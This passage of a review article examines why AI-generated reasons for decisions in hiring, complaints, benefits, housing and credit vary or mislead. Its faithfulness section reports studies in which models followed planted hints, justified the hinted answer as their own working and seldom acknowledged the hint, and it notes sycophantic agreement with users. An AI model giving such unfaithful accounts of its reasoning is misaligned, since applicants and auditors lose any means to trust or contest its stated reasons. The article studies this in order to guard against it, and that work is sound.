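Hiring studies have used name swaps to test decisions for much longer, and the recent results are mixed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes a test in hiring, lending and medical triage that was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed the analysis before collecting the data. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The test could detect a gap of about half a percentage point in yes-or-no hiring decisions. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did.

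*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications and found racial gaps in hiring. Only one model favored White-sounding names. The direction of the gaps changed between models from 2023 and models from 2024, so an audit of one generation is a poor guide to the next.

### The same complaint in 36 styles

How people write also reveals something about them. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took complaints about financial companies from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of neighborhood, two education levels and three levels of socioeconomic status. Priest instructed the models to keep every fact and change only the style.

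Three systems then chose between no action, a fix without money, and money. Two were ordinary language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev 1.13.0, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Priest preregistered the main hypotheses and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier exploration. With 36 styles and two rewriting models, these complaints produced 72,000 texts.

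Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies. The gaps were real but tiny. The largest gap in the share of complaints awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83). Pooling these complaints with 2,000 from the exploratory stage gave a somewhat larger gap of 0.84 points between high-status and low-status styles.

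Individual results were much less steady:

| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions that disagree about money | Complaints on which the 36 versions are not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev, set to award money as often as each GPT model | 8.6% and 11.4% | 3.3% and 2.6% | 10.0–12.6% |

Both results can be true because the gap between groups is what remains after opposite changes cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people each write their complaint in a high-school style and a college style (the numbers are invented but close to GPT-4o-mini's). In 21 cases only the college version gets money, and in 17 cases only the high-school version does. The style decides the outcome for 38 people, or 3.8%. But most of those changes offset each other, so the gap between the groups is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points, and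 a regulator who looked only at group averages would see almost nothing wrong.

The 3.8% disagreement rate also understates the risk to people who deserve money, because most complaints got none in any style. In half of the disagreements, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version wins money and the second doesn't. Since 8.6% of versions win, a winning complaint would lose in another style about 22% of the time (1.9/8.6). The same calculation for GPT-5-mini gives 28%.

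Some of the disagreement between two versions of a text would probably have occurred without any rewriting. When Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini some days later, 2.8% of the decisions changed. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8%, because it includes changes among all three outcomes.

Jev's probabilities allow a finer breakdown. Priest measured how much probability moved from one remedy to another under different changes:

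- the same text scored twice: 0.021;
- the same text with the options in reverse order: 0.058;
- two rewrites in the same style, one by each rewriting model: 0.091;
- two rewrites in different styles, one by each rewriting model: 0.092.

The last two figures are nearly equal, so rewording a complaint mattered a good deal, but the social group suggested by the style hardly mattered. In a separate analysis, Priest estimated that consistent style effects explained 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money across versions of the same complaint. This analysis covers only Jev, and the GPT models could behave differently.

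Small gaps between styles would mean little if the facts of a complaint didn't affect the decision either, so Priest also changed the facts. GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss or recasting the problem as the customer's own mistake. When it then decided the edited complaints, it awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the bank was at fault than when the customer was. On the three-step scale of remedies, the effect of the facts was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

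To check whether the rewrites had changed the facts too, Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare all 36 rewrites of each of 40 complaints with the originals, without showing them the decisions. Claude flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. Both models had caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits, so they could recognize large changes but often disagreed about subtle ones.

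Priest then excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged or in which the dollar amounts didn't match. On those 40 complaints, GPT-4o-mini still gave two versions different monetary decisions 4.7% of the time, down from 5.0%. Altered facts therefore don't seem to explain most of its instability. The estimate for Jev was too imprecise to rule out a larger role for altered facts.

The writing styles are a weakness because they reflect a language model's idea of how an old, rural or low-status person writes, and real complainants may differ less, or in other ways. Priest did not vary dialect, race or gender. The prompt also included the statement that only about 3% of complaints lead to compensation, and results might differ without it. The study did not establish which remedy was correct, so a system could be completely consistent and still be wrong every time.

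The prompt for the two GPT models asked for a short reason as well as a remedy, but Priest analyzed only the remedies. Two complainants may both have received nothing, but for different reasons. *The Stability Trap* (2026) suggests that this can happen often, though it studied a task far from benefits or credit. It tested language models as judges of whether a text followed instructions. Across repeated runs, they gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but the evidence they cited varied widely.

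### Asking about benefits after an earlier conversation

A person may also reveal who they are before they ask their question. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added the same questions to the end of each. One set of 100 questions covered 50 US government benefits. Each question gave the relevant facts about the person and asked whether they were eligible, yes or no. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

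The earlier conversation affected the models' answers when it should not have. Given identical questions, both models in the study, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men. The average differences were small, a few hundredths on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.04 would lower an even chance of a "yes" to 49%. Across many thousands of inquiries, that could still put some people off applying.

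The researchers also report the share of questions each model answered differently for each group, which passed 50% in some tasks. They counted a question if its difference was significant at the 5% level. One question in 20 would meet that threshold by chance, and with thousands of conversations per question, even a trivial difference can meet it. The share is therefore a poor guide to how large the differences were.

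It is also unclear what the models were reacting to. The paper's title suggests it was the way people talk, but the conversations also differed in topic, and some people may have stated their sex or age outright. The cause hardly matters to a benefits office. If its chatbot keeps the session history, Ana and Ben can type the same question and get different answers because of something they wrote earlier.

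### Who should get housing first?

The most unstable results come from a task without a clear rule. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability, using real answers to the city's intake questionnaires. To keep the data private, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own machines.

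A model can't reliably rank hundreds of households at once. The researchers therefore showed it two at a time, asked which should get the more intensive help, and combined the answers into a full ranking. They included each possible pair with a probability of 40%, so in the group of 325 single adults each household faced about 130 others. Then they ran the whole procedure again and compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones:

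| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Even the best of these is low for two runs on the same data, and DeepSeek's two rankings of young people were almost unrelated. The random choice of pairs probably caused some of the difference between runs, but with so many comparisons per household it is unlikely to have caused most of it. A family near the top of one list could easily have been in the middle of the other.

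The apparent grounds for the rankings changed as well. Pokharel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each ranking to find which questionnaire answers best predicted a household's place, and the top five answers overlapped little between runs. For single adults, living in a car counted slightly one way in Llama's first ranking and slightly the other way in its second. The researchers inferred these patterns from the rankings and did not ask the models for reasons, so a letter explaining a household's place might have cited something else entirely.

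Larger models did better on an easier version of the task. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, compared ten pairs of household profiles, ten times per pair. They mostly made the same choice each time for the same pair, but a model might favor the needier household in one pair and the household more likely to do well in the next. An applicant would find that hard to challenge, because each choice is repeatable but no single principle covers them all.

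### Older models and made-up letters

The five main studies tested these models:

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large (December 2025 version), Ministral 14B |
| Veldanda | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3 32B |
| Priest | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Jev 1.13.0 |
| Kearney and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B |
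| Pokharel and colleagues, ranking task | Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek 7B |

Most of these models have successors. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. By June 2026, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) had reported results for GPT 5.5, Claude 4.7 and Llama 4, and Priest used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to help prepare the study. Jev 1.14 had replaced version 1.13.0 in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) by late October. The housing rankings are the most dated, and a current model might not do as badly.

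Newer models seem fairly steady on some tasks. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, GPT 5.5 gave consistent answers across ten runs on 97.0% of questions and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* sent 50 questions twice to five models of Jev's type. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. But neither study changed the wording of a question or the identity of the person asking. Repeating an identical request is the easiest test of consistency, and Jev's results show that rewording can matter several times as much as repetition.

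The results for older models still matter, because organizations often keep a cheap model for routine letters long after a better one appears. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that agencies with little money, or those that host a small model themselves to protect privacy, may send less faithful explanations. But paying more didn't solve everything, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model they tested, was the one that added the disclaimers.

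None of the five studies examined a letter that an agency, lender or platform had sent. A working system might insert the ground for the decision from a fixed list, reject any letter that contradicts the file, or have a caseworker edit the draft, and each of these steps could remove or add differences. We therefore can't use the rates in these experiments to estimate how often real applicants get different reasons. The studies were also in English and did not test whether recipients understood their letters or appealed more successfully with one version than another. The St. Louis questionnaires came from real people in need of housing, but the models' rankings did not affect who received it.

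## What makes the reasons vary, and what reduces the variation?

Two people with the same case can get different reasons because of random sampling, rounding in the hardware, the wording of the prompt, what the system knows about each person, a new version of the model, or randomness in an attribution method such as SHAP. Each cause needs its own fix. Setting the temperature to zero, for example, deals only with random sampling.

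### Random sampling

At temperatures above zero, an early random word choice can affect the rest of the letter. Suppose there are two valid grounds for refusing Ben, and the model starts with his income 55% of the time and with the missing proof of rent 45% of the time (invented numbers). About 45 out of 100 letters would then start with the missing proof of rent.

Answers vary most when the question leaves room for choice. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times and scored the similarity of its answers, with 1 as the closest match. Factual questions, such as the publication reference, scored 0.92, while the average over all questions was 0.66. Identifying legal issues also leaves room for choice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the issues in 50 court judgments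 twice, and its two lists agreed less (78.3%) than two human experts' lists did (88.1%).

An engineer can set the temperature to zero or fix the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, so that an identical prompt gets the same draws. Ana and Ben may still get different reasons, because their prompts contain different names and dates and so produce slightly different probabilities. Temperature zero also doesn't give the model a better basis for choosing a reason. In the example above, Ben's letter would always lead with his income until some trivial edit to the prompt lowered the probability of that choice from 55% to below 50%, and then it would always lead with the rent.

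### Different answers at temperature zero

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect a total. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A language model performs a huge number of such sums, and their order can depend on the graphics processor (GPU) and on the *batch*, the group of requests the server handles together, so Ana's letter could depend on who else was using the server. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), batching often causes the differences users see, and fixing the seed does not prevent this.

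These shifts are tiny and usually harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect words whose probability is near 0 or 1 but matter for words whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. If two grounds are about equally likely, a small shift can change which one appears in the letter.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured what this does to decisions. They used 204,204 public records on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. A language model with 4 billion parameters gave each record a score, and anyone above a fixed threshold counted as selected. Zhang and Chu then changed how the computer did the arithmetic and counted the decisions that differed from a very precise 64-bit calculation:

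| Arithmetic | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit, on three GPUs | 0 |
| TF32, a faster mode with coarser rounding, on two GPUs | 41 and 39 |
| 16-bit | 586 |
| 8-bit, in common serving software | 3,654 |

TF32 changed only about one decision in 5,000, but the two GPUs often changed decisions for different people, with only about 22 records changed on both. The 8-bit setup changed 1.8% of decisions. With a larger model, it raised the share of people selected in the employment task from 45% to 54%. Zhang and Chu don't attribute the 8-bit results to arithmetic alone, because that setup also rounds the model's weights and runs different software. The small model was barely better than chance at predicting readmissions, so a better model might give different rates. The study did not look at written reasons.

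Every decision that TF32 changed was close to the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in five runs of Jev on a grading task. Jev's verdict changed at least once on 2.9% of items, always where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. An agency could therefore send close cases to a caseworker, but this would miss some of the 8-bit changes, because some of those decisions were much further from the threshold.

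Engineers can also make the calculation independent of the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 63% slowdown in one core operation when they do, and suggests this is why few live services use the method. A benefits agency might accept the delay, since refusal letters don't have to be produced instantly, but an agency that rents a model from a provider usually can't make that choice. It can at least ask which precision and software version the provider uses, and rerun a set of old cases whenever either changes.

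### The wording of the prompt

Priest's study of consumer complaints best breaks down how much wording matters. For Jev, Priest attributed 47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint to which of two models rewrote it, and another 39% mostly to the wording of each rewrite. The order of the answer options and random noise together accounted for 12%. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six possible orders therefore did little. Jev's answers about money still differed between two versions of a complaint 3.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% before averaging.

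Typing errors can change the apparent reason for a decision without changing the decision. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had six models classify film reviews, other short opinions and news items. They identified the most important word in each text by removing one word at a time and noting which removal lowered the model's confidence most, then repeated this on damaged or reworded copies. When the classification stayed the same, the most important word still changed in 47% of cases for BERT, an older type of language model, and in 7.5% for the much larger Llama 70B.

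How often the top word changed depended heavily on the kind of edit. Replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, changed it only 2–3% of the time. Deleting words changed it 83% of the time in the older models and 20% in the newer ones. Some of the changes from deletion are expected, because a deletion can remove the top word itself.

Giving the model the same source documents for everyone does not stop its answers from varying. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that two people who phrase a question differently can get different lists even when the system retrieves the same documents for both. It proposes training the model to give the same information however the question is phrased. For decision letters, a simpler option is to leave the applicant's own text out of the prompt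 and include only the recorded facts.

### What the system knows about the person

Any information about the person in the prompt can change which words the model produces, even if it has nothing to do with the decision. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that words connected with a user's irrelevant stored preferences had almost no chance of appearing without the stored memory, but became much more likely with it. If Ana once complained to the agency's chatbot about her landlord, a letter about her income might mention her rent.

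*The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that memory can also make models work better for some users than for others. The models took tests of emotional understanding about other people's situations, so the user's identity should have made no difference, but they did better when the stored profile described someone privileged. Kearney and colleagues found a similar effect when benefit questions followed an earlier conversation.

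Opinions matter because language models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If an applicant asks a chatbot, "You refused me because of my rent, didn't you?", the chatbot might say yes even if the actual reason was income. None of these studies tested that case. Sycophancy can't explain Veldanda's results, because those prompts didn't include a user's opinion.

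Writing style is harder to keep out of a decision when the person's own text is the evidence, as in a complaint. Priest found that the small gaps by education and status in GPT-4o-mini's decisions had much more to do with vocabulary, grammar and politeness than with the content of the complaint. Asking the model about the writer would not have revealed this, because it labeled 96% of the texts as written by a young person and 92% as written by a college graduate, even though its decisions differed between styles.

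Agencies can prevent most of these effects by starting a new session for every letter, switching off stored memory, and including only the facts that the rule uses.

### A new version of the model

Software often requests a model by a general name such as "latest", and the provider decides which version answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used such a name and did not record the version in its main runs. There is good evidence that it was Jev 1.13.0 only because a separate test logged the version on the same day. An agency with the same gap in its records could not say which model had written a disputed letter. It can avoid this by requesting a specific version and storing its name with each letter.

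Retraining a scoring model can change the reasons given for decisions even if every decision stays the same. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Networks with similar accuracy sometimes made the same prediction from different features. For data in tables, changing the starting weights generally had the largest effect on which features ranked as most important. The data included spoken letters and handwritten digits, so the size of the effect in lending is unknown.

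Both explanations may be right here, because the two models use different factors. A lender should therefore avoid changing models partway through a group of applications, and compare the old and new models' reasons on stored cases before switching.

### Randomness in the attribution method

Alice's two contradictory lists came from a single model, so retraining can't explain them. Hwang and colleagues call the problem *explanation multiplicity*. It exists for a case if two runs of the same pipeline are likely enough to disagree by more than a chosen amount:

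Pr[δ(φ, φ′) > τ] ≥ α

Here φ and φ′ are the SHAP values from the two runs, and δ measures how far apart they are. The researcher chooses τ, how large a disagreement must be to count, and α, how often such disagreements must occur.

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per person, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. They first kept the scoring model fixed and varied the random seed of SHAP, then did the reverse. Each run used 100 background records, the other people whose values stand in for hidden features. The table shows results for a neural network called FT-Transformer, with the model fixed:

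| Dataset | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top factor |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% |
| Census income | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% |

The SHAP values barely changed, but several factors had nearly equal values, so a small shift was enough to swap them in the lists. A lender that checked only whether the values were stable would have missed this. Retraining the model generally changed the lists more than rerunning SHAP did on the two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, and less on the two larger ones.

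Alice's reasons were unusually inconsistent. The model put her risk at 94%, so the decision was not close, but no factor appeared in the top three in more than three of her five runs. The median German Credit applicant had three factors that appeared there in at least four runs.

Using more background records reduces the variation. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, using 1,600 records instead of 100 cut the share of pairs whose top three reasons differed from 49% to 19%. With 100 records, one set of SHAP runs for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one GPU, or about ten seconds per person. If the time grows in proportion, 1,600 records would take under three minutes per person, which seems reasonable for explaining a refused loan.

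Other fixes make the lists repeatable without making them more accurate. Fixing the seed keeps whichever list the first run happened to produce. Summarizing the background records with K-Means made the lists very steady, but with a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of them had a different top three from a calculation that used all the training data, compared with 6% when the background records were chosen at random. Hwang and colleagues note that using K-Means in effect changes the question slightly, so the difference is not simply an error. Still, a lender that adopted it to look consistent could consistently give applicants factors that the full data would not support.

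Listing only the factors that reach the top three in at least four of five runs would be more honest. Alice would then get no reasons, so the lender would need a more exact calculation or a simpler model before writing to her.

### How well did the remedies work?

Three of the studies of unequal treatment also tested remedies:

| Remedy | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore personal traits, or to treat everyone equally (Veldanda) | Gaps in how far the text changes with the outcome fell 78–95% | Length, tone, hedging and reading level |
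| Withhold sex, age, race and health (Van den Bulck and colleagues) | Most gaps in content and tone caused by those labels | False reasons triggered by other facts |
| Use a more faithful model (Van den Bulck and colleagues) | No significant gaps in accuracy | Unneeded disclaimers and some gaps in tone |
| Rewrite every complaint in one style (Priest) | GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps fell 94% and 87% | Stability of individual decisions; two of Jev's gaps reversed |

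The large fall in Veldanda's study is hard to interpret. With the instructions, switching to the opposite outcome changed the text by similar amounts for both names, which could happen if the two people's explanations were equally specific or equally generic. For Qwen3 32B, the gap in length grew from 74 words to 101 when the prompt included an instruction to ignore personal traits, though the increase was not statistically significant.

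Veldanda suggests that differences in style come from training and that instructions can't remove them. A simpler possibility, which can't be ruled out without a repeat-run baseline, is that much of the original difference was incidental variation that any change of name would cause. There is no reason to expect an instruction to be fair to reduce that variation.

Withholding personal attributes is easy, and in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study it almost eliminated the disclaimers about race and the comments on students' health. But it also made GPT-4o-mini more likely to replace an employee's true details with those of a typical successful employee, which happened in 20 of 38 cases with the attributes withheld and in 6 with them disclosed. Only the two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the attributes were withheld. With 100 people per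 dataset, the study could have missed small differences.

Priest tested rewriting on 500 complaints, each in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini turned every version into plain, neutral, polite prose before the system chose a remedy. The reductions of 94% and 87% were measured on the three-step scale of remedies. GPT-4o-mini's status gap in the share of complaints awarded money fell only by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points, and the estimates were imprecise. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions.

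With Jev, the same rewriting turned small gaps in favor of older and college-educated styles into gaps of similar size against them. It did not make individual decisions detectably steadier in either system, probably because a rewrite is one more paraphrase. Two versions of a complaint come out in the same style but in different words, and the systems respond to the words.

Priest also tried rewriting each complaint in three styles and taking a majority vote. Decisions about money then differed between two versions of a complaint 3.6% of the time instead of 4.1% with GPT-4o-mini, and 1.9% instead of 2.3% with Jev. The gain is small, and it requires three rewrites and three decisions per complaint.

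### Fixing the ground before writing the letter

All of these remedies try to make a language model's text more even. An agency can instead settle the ground before the model writes anything. For Ben, who earns too much and also forgot his proof of rent, the process would run like this:

1. Decide. A rule engine checks every rule, without stopping at the first one he fails, and refuses the application.
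2. Store the reason codes. The engine saves one code for income, with the figures $2,000 and $1,700, and another for the missing proof, with the date of the request. It also saves the version of the rules. A written policy says which codes go into the letter and in what order. This matters whenever several grounds would each justify a refusal, as in the food-assistance example in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026).
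3. Generate the wording from the codes alone. The prompt contains the codes, an approved explanation of each, the figures, and the language and reading level Ben needs. It leaves out his name, chat history and personal traits. Software adds the name and address afterward.
4. Check the text against the codes. The letter must mention both grounds, add no others, and give the right figures. If it fails, the software tries once more and then sends a fixed template.
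5. Keep both. The agency stores the codes and the exact letter together, along with the prompt and the model version.

In credit scoring, the second step needs a stable way to turn scores into codes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites official US guidance that the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", so the model must not add a plausible factor that was not scored.

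The fourth step is necessary because a strict prompt is not enough. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit system that gave a language model the four main factors and their directions and always took the most likely next word. In the case they examined, the letter still presented three factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. One case with a small model (2.7 billion parameters) is little evidence of how often such errors occur, but it shows that they can occur without sampling.

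The check can fail too. Ordinary software can compare dollar amounts reliably, but recognizing a ground in free text usually takes another language model. The one that Van den Bulck and colleagues used made mistakes in 6 of 100 letters. At that rate, an agency that sent 100,000 letters a year would have thousands misread. A translated letter needs its own check because the translation may drop a phrase like "before tax".

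For many programs, a language model may not be worth the trouble. If an agency has 40 reason codes, staff can write and test 40 paragraphs in each language it needs. A model is more useful for answering follow-up questions or adapting a letter to an unusual need. None of the studies here tested the full five-step process on real applicants, so the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts.

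Fixing the ground also can't correct earlier errors. If a caseworker enters the $400 gift that Ben never received, the code, the letter and the check will all be based on the same wrong income. Ben will at least see in the letter the figure he needs to dispute.

### When the language model makes the decision

The design helps much less when a language model decides the case itself, because any reason code it gives comes from the same unstable process as the decision. If one run approves Ana and another refuses her, storing the codes records the disagreement but does not resolve it. The check in step 4 does not help either, since a letter may match its code even when another run would have made the opposite decision.

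Where the rule is clear, the agency can give the model a smaller job. The model could read a payslip and fill in the monthly income, Ana could confirm the figure, and a rule engine could apply the limit. Models answer factual questions much more consistently than open-ended ones, and if the model misreads a payslip, Ana can see and correct the error.

Fields alone can't settle some decisions, such as whether a hospital stay excuses a missed deadline. In these cases, the agency could run the model several times on the same file, with small changes in wording, and send the case to a caseworker whenever the results differ. Taking a majority vote instead would hide those disagreements from the agency and the applicant. The caseworker's judgment may also vary, but requiring the caseworker to record which fact settled the case gives the applicant something specific to contest.

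## Can reasons be uniform and still be false or useless?

An agency could remove every source of variation in its explanations and still give everyone the same wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini came close to this with the Saudi employees, repeatedly presenting a few years of experience as a weakness. A reason can also be true for everyone but useless, because fixing the problem it names doesn't reverse the refusal.

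### The same false reason for everyone

Researchers could catch the error about experience because the scoring model left a record of which factors had changed the score. A language model that makes the decision itself leaves no such record, so researchers test its explanations by introducing a factor that influences the decision and checking whether the model mentions it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers reordered answer options to nudge GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward one of them. The models often chose that option, justified it in detail even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the order. In a later experiment, researchers put an answer into the prompt, for example adding "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The models usually gave that answer and presented it as the result of their own working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet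 acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Something similar could happen in a benefits office. Suppose a caseworker types "doubtful" on some files about missed deadlines, and a model refuses those people because of that word but tells each one that their excuse lacked evidence. An auditor who compared the letters would find them consistent.

Those models are several generations old, and some later findings are better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, which suggests that they can better identify what their decisions depend on. But one style of prompt made the edits smaller and closer to the reasons people would give, and also less faithful. An agency that adjusts its prompt until the reasons sound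 right may therefore make them less faithful.

Models that reason at length before answering are more faithful than those that don't, though still "far from perfect", according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task is too hard to do without it, and that a model may go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. Comparing one income with one limit is easy, so the written reasoning in a benefits case may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

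Models also give false reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which frontier models contradicted themselves, for example by answering "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. A correct decision does not guarantee faithful reasoning either, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It also found that the final answer was less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). If this holds for benefits decisions, stated reasons are least trustworthy in close cases, where they also vary most.

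*Position* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which an auditor changes the fact that the model's explanation cited as decisive and runs the case again. If Ana's letter gives her income as the reason for refusal, the auditor could lower that figure to $1,600. A model that still refused her would probably be relying on something else. But the check fails for Ben, who earns too much and also forgot his proof of rent. With a lower income he would still be refused over the missing proof, so a true reason would look false.

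### Why faithfulness has no single test

Other tests have blind spots of their own, and they can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known ones. Each uses a score for how strongly the model supports its decision, and alters the application to see how the score responds:

- *Infidelity* is for explanations that give each factor a number, which the test reads as a prediction of how far the score will fall without that factor. It is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better.
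- *Sufficiency* keeps only the factors that the explanation names. It is the score for the full application minus the score for what is left. A low value means that the named factors support the decision almost by themselves.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes the named factors and takes the same difference. A high value means that the decision depended on them.

Their worked example has four abstract factors, which for a refused loan could be a short credit history, a high balance, late payments and recent inquiries from other lenders. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. With only two factors left, the score is:

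- history and balance: 1;
- balance and late payments: 7;
- late payments and inquiries: 6;
- history and inquiries: 5.

Now take three explanations, each of which gives the factors different numbers and names the two with the highest:

| Explanation | Numbers given to the four factors | Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
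|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | History, balance | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Balance, late payments | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Late payments, inquiries | 28 | 14 | **19** |

For the same applicant, model and decision, the two tests rank explanations A and C in opposite order. A does best on infidelity because its numbers exactly match how far the score falls when each of the four factors is removed alone, and C does worst. C does best on comprehensiveness because removing late payments and inquiries together lowers the score by 19, even though removing either alone hardly changes it.

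Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask which test is right. They rebuilt eight published tests from three choices: which altered cases to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. All eight measure whether the explanation accurately describes the model's behavior. Their results differ because a list of factors can be read in several ways, and it may be accurate on one reading but not on another. "Short credit history" could mean that the refusal depended on it, that it was enough for a refusal, or that it accounted for the largest share of the score.

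This affects how much reassurance several tests can give. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several tests for written reasoning because there is no gold standard. That is sensible when the tests are imperfect measures of the same thing. If they check different claims, a lender could pass most of them and fail the one that matters to applicants, so it should first decide what its letters claim. Shanklin and colleagues' argument covers lists and weights of factors, and leaves other kinds of explanation for later work.

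### A bank's method for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues try out their approach on adverse action notices, the notices of reasons that US lenders must provide when they refuse credit. They examine a method by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works like this:

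1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Group overlapping features into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as one factor for several measures of late payment.
3. Start from the reference and switch its factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, noting how far each switch moves the score. Average the results over every possible order, as in the earlier SHAP example.
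4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The method compares the applicant with a single reference and tries every combination, so it needs no random sampling. The same application always gets the same list as long as the model and reference don't change.

Nair and colleagues used simulated credit card data to show why related measures should be grouped before reasons are chosen. Applicants were refused if their risk of default was above 25%. For an applicant at 29.4%, length of credit history accounted for 59% of the gap from the reference and recent inquiries for 36%, which gives two clear reasons. For another applicant, at 85.8%, three separate measures of late payment accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and credit history for 27%, so a notice giving the top two reasons would have named late payment twice. After grouping, late payments accounted for 76% and credit history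 for 30%, with small negative shares for balances and use of credit.

The choice of reference is less well justified. The demonstration used one with a risk of only 1.6%, far lower than the applicant needed for approval. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because applicants want to know where they fell short. Official guidance lists this kind of comparison as one acceptable method, and Nair and colleagues' procedure would allow it.

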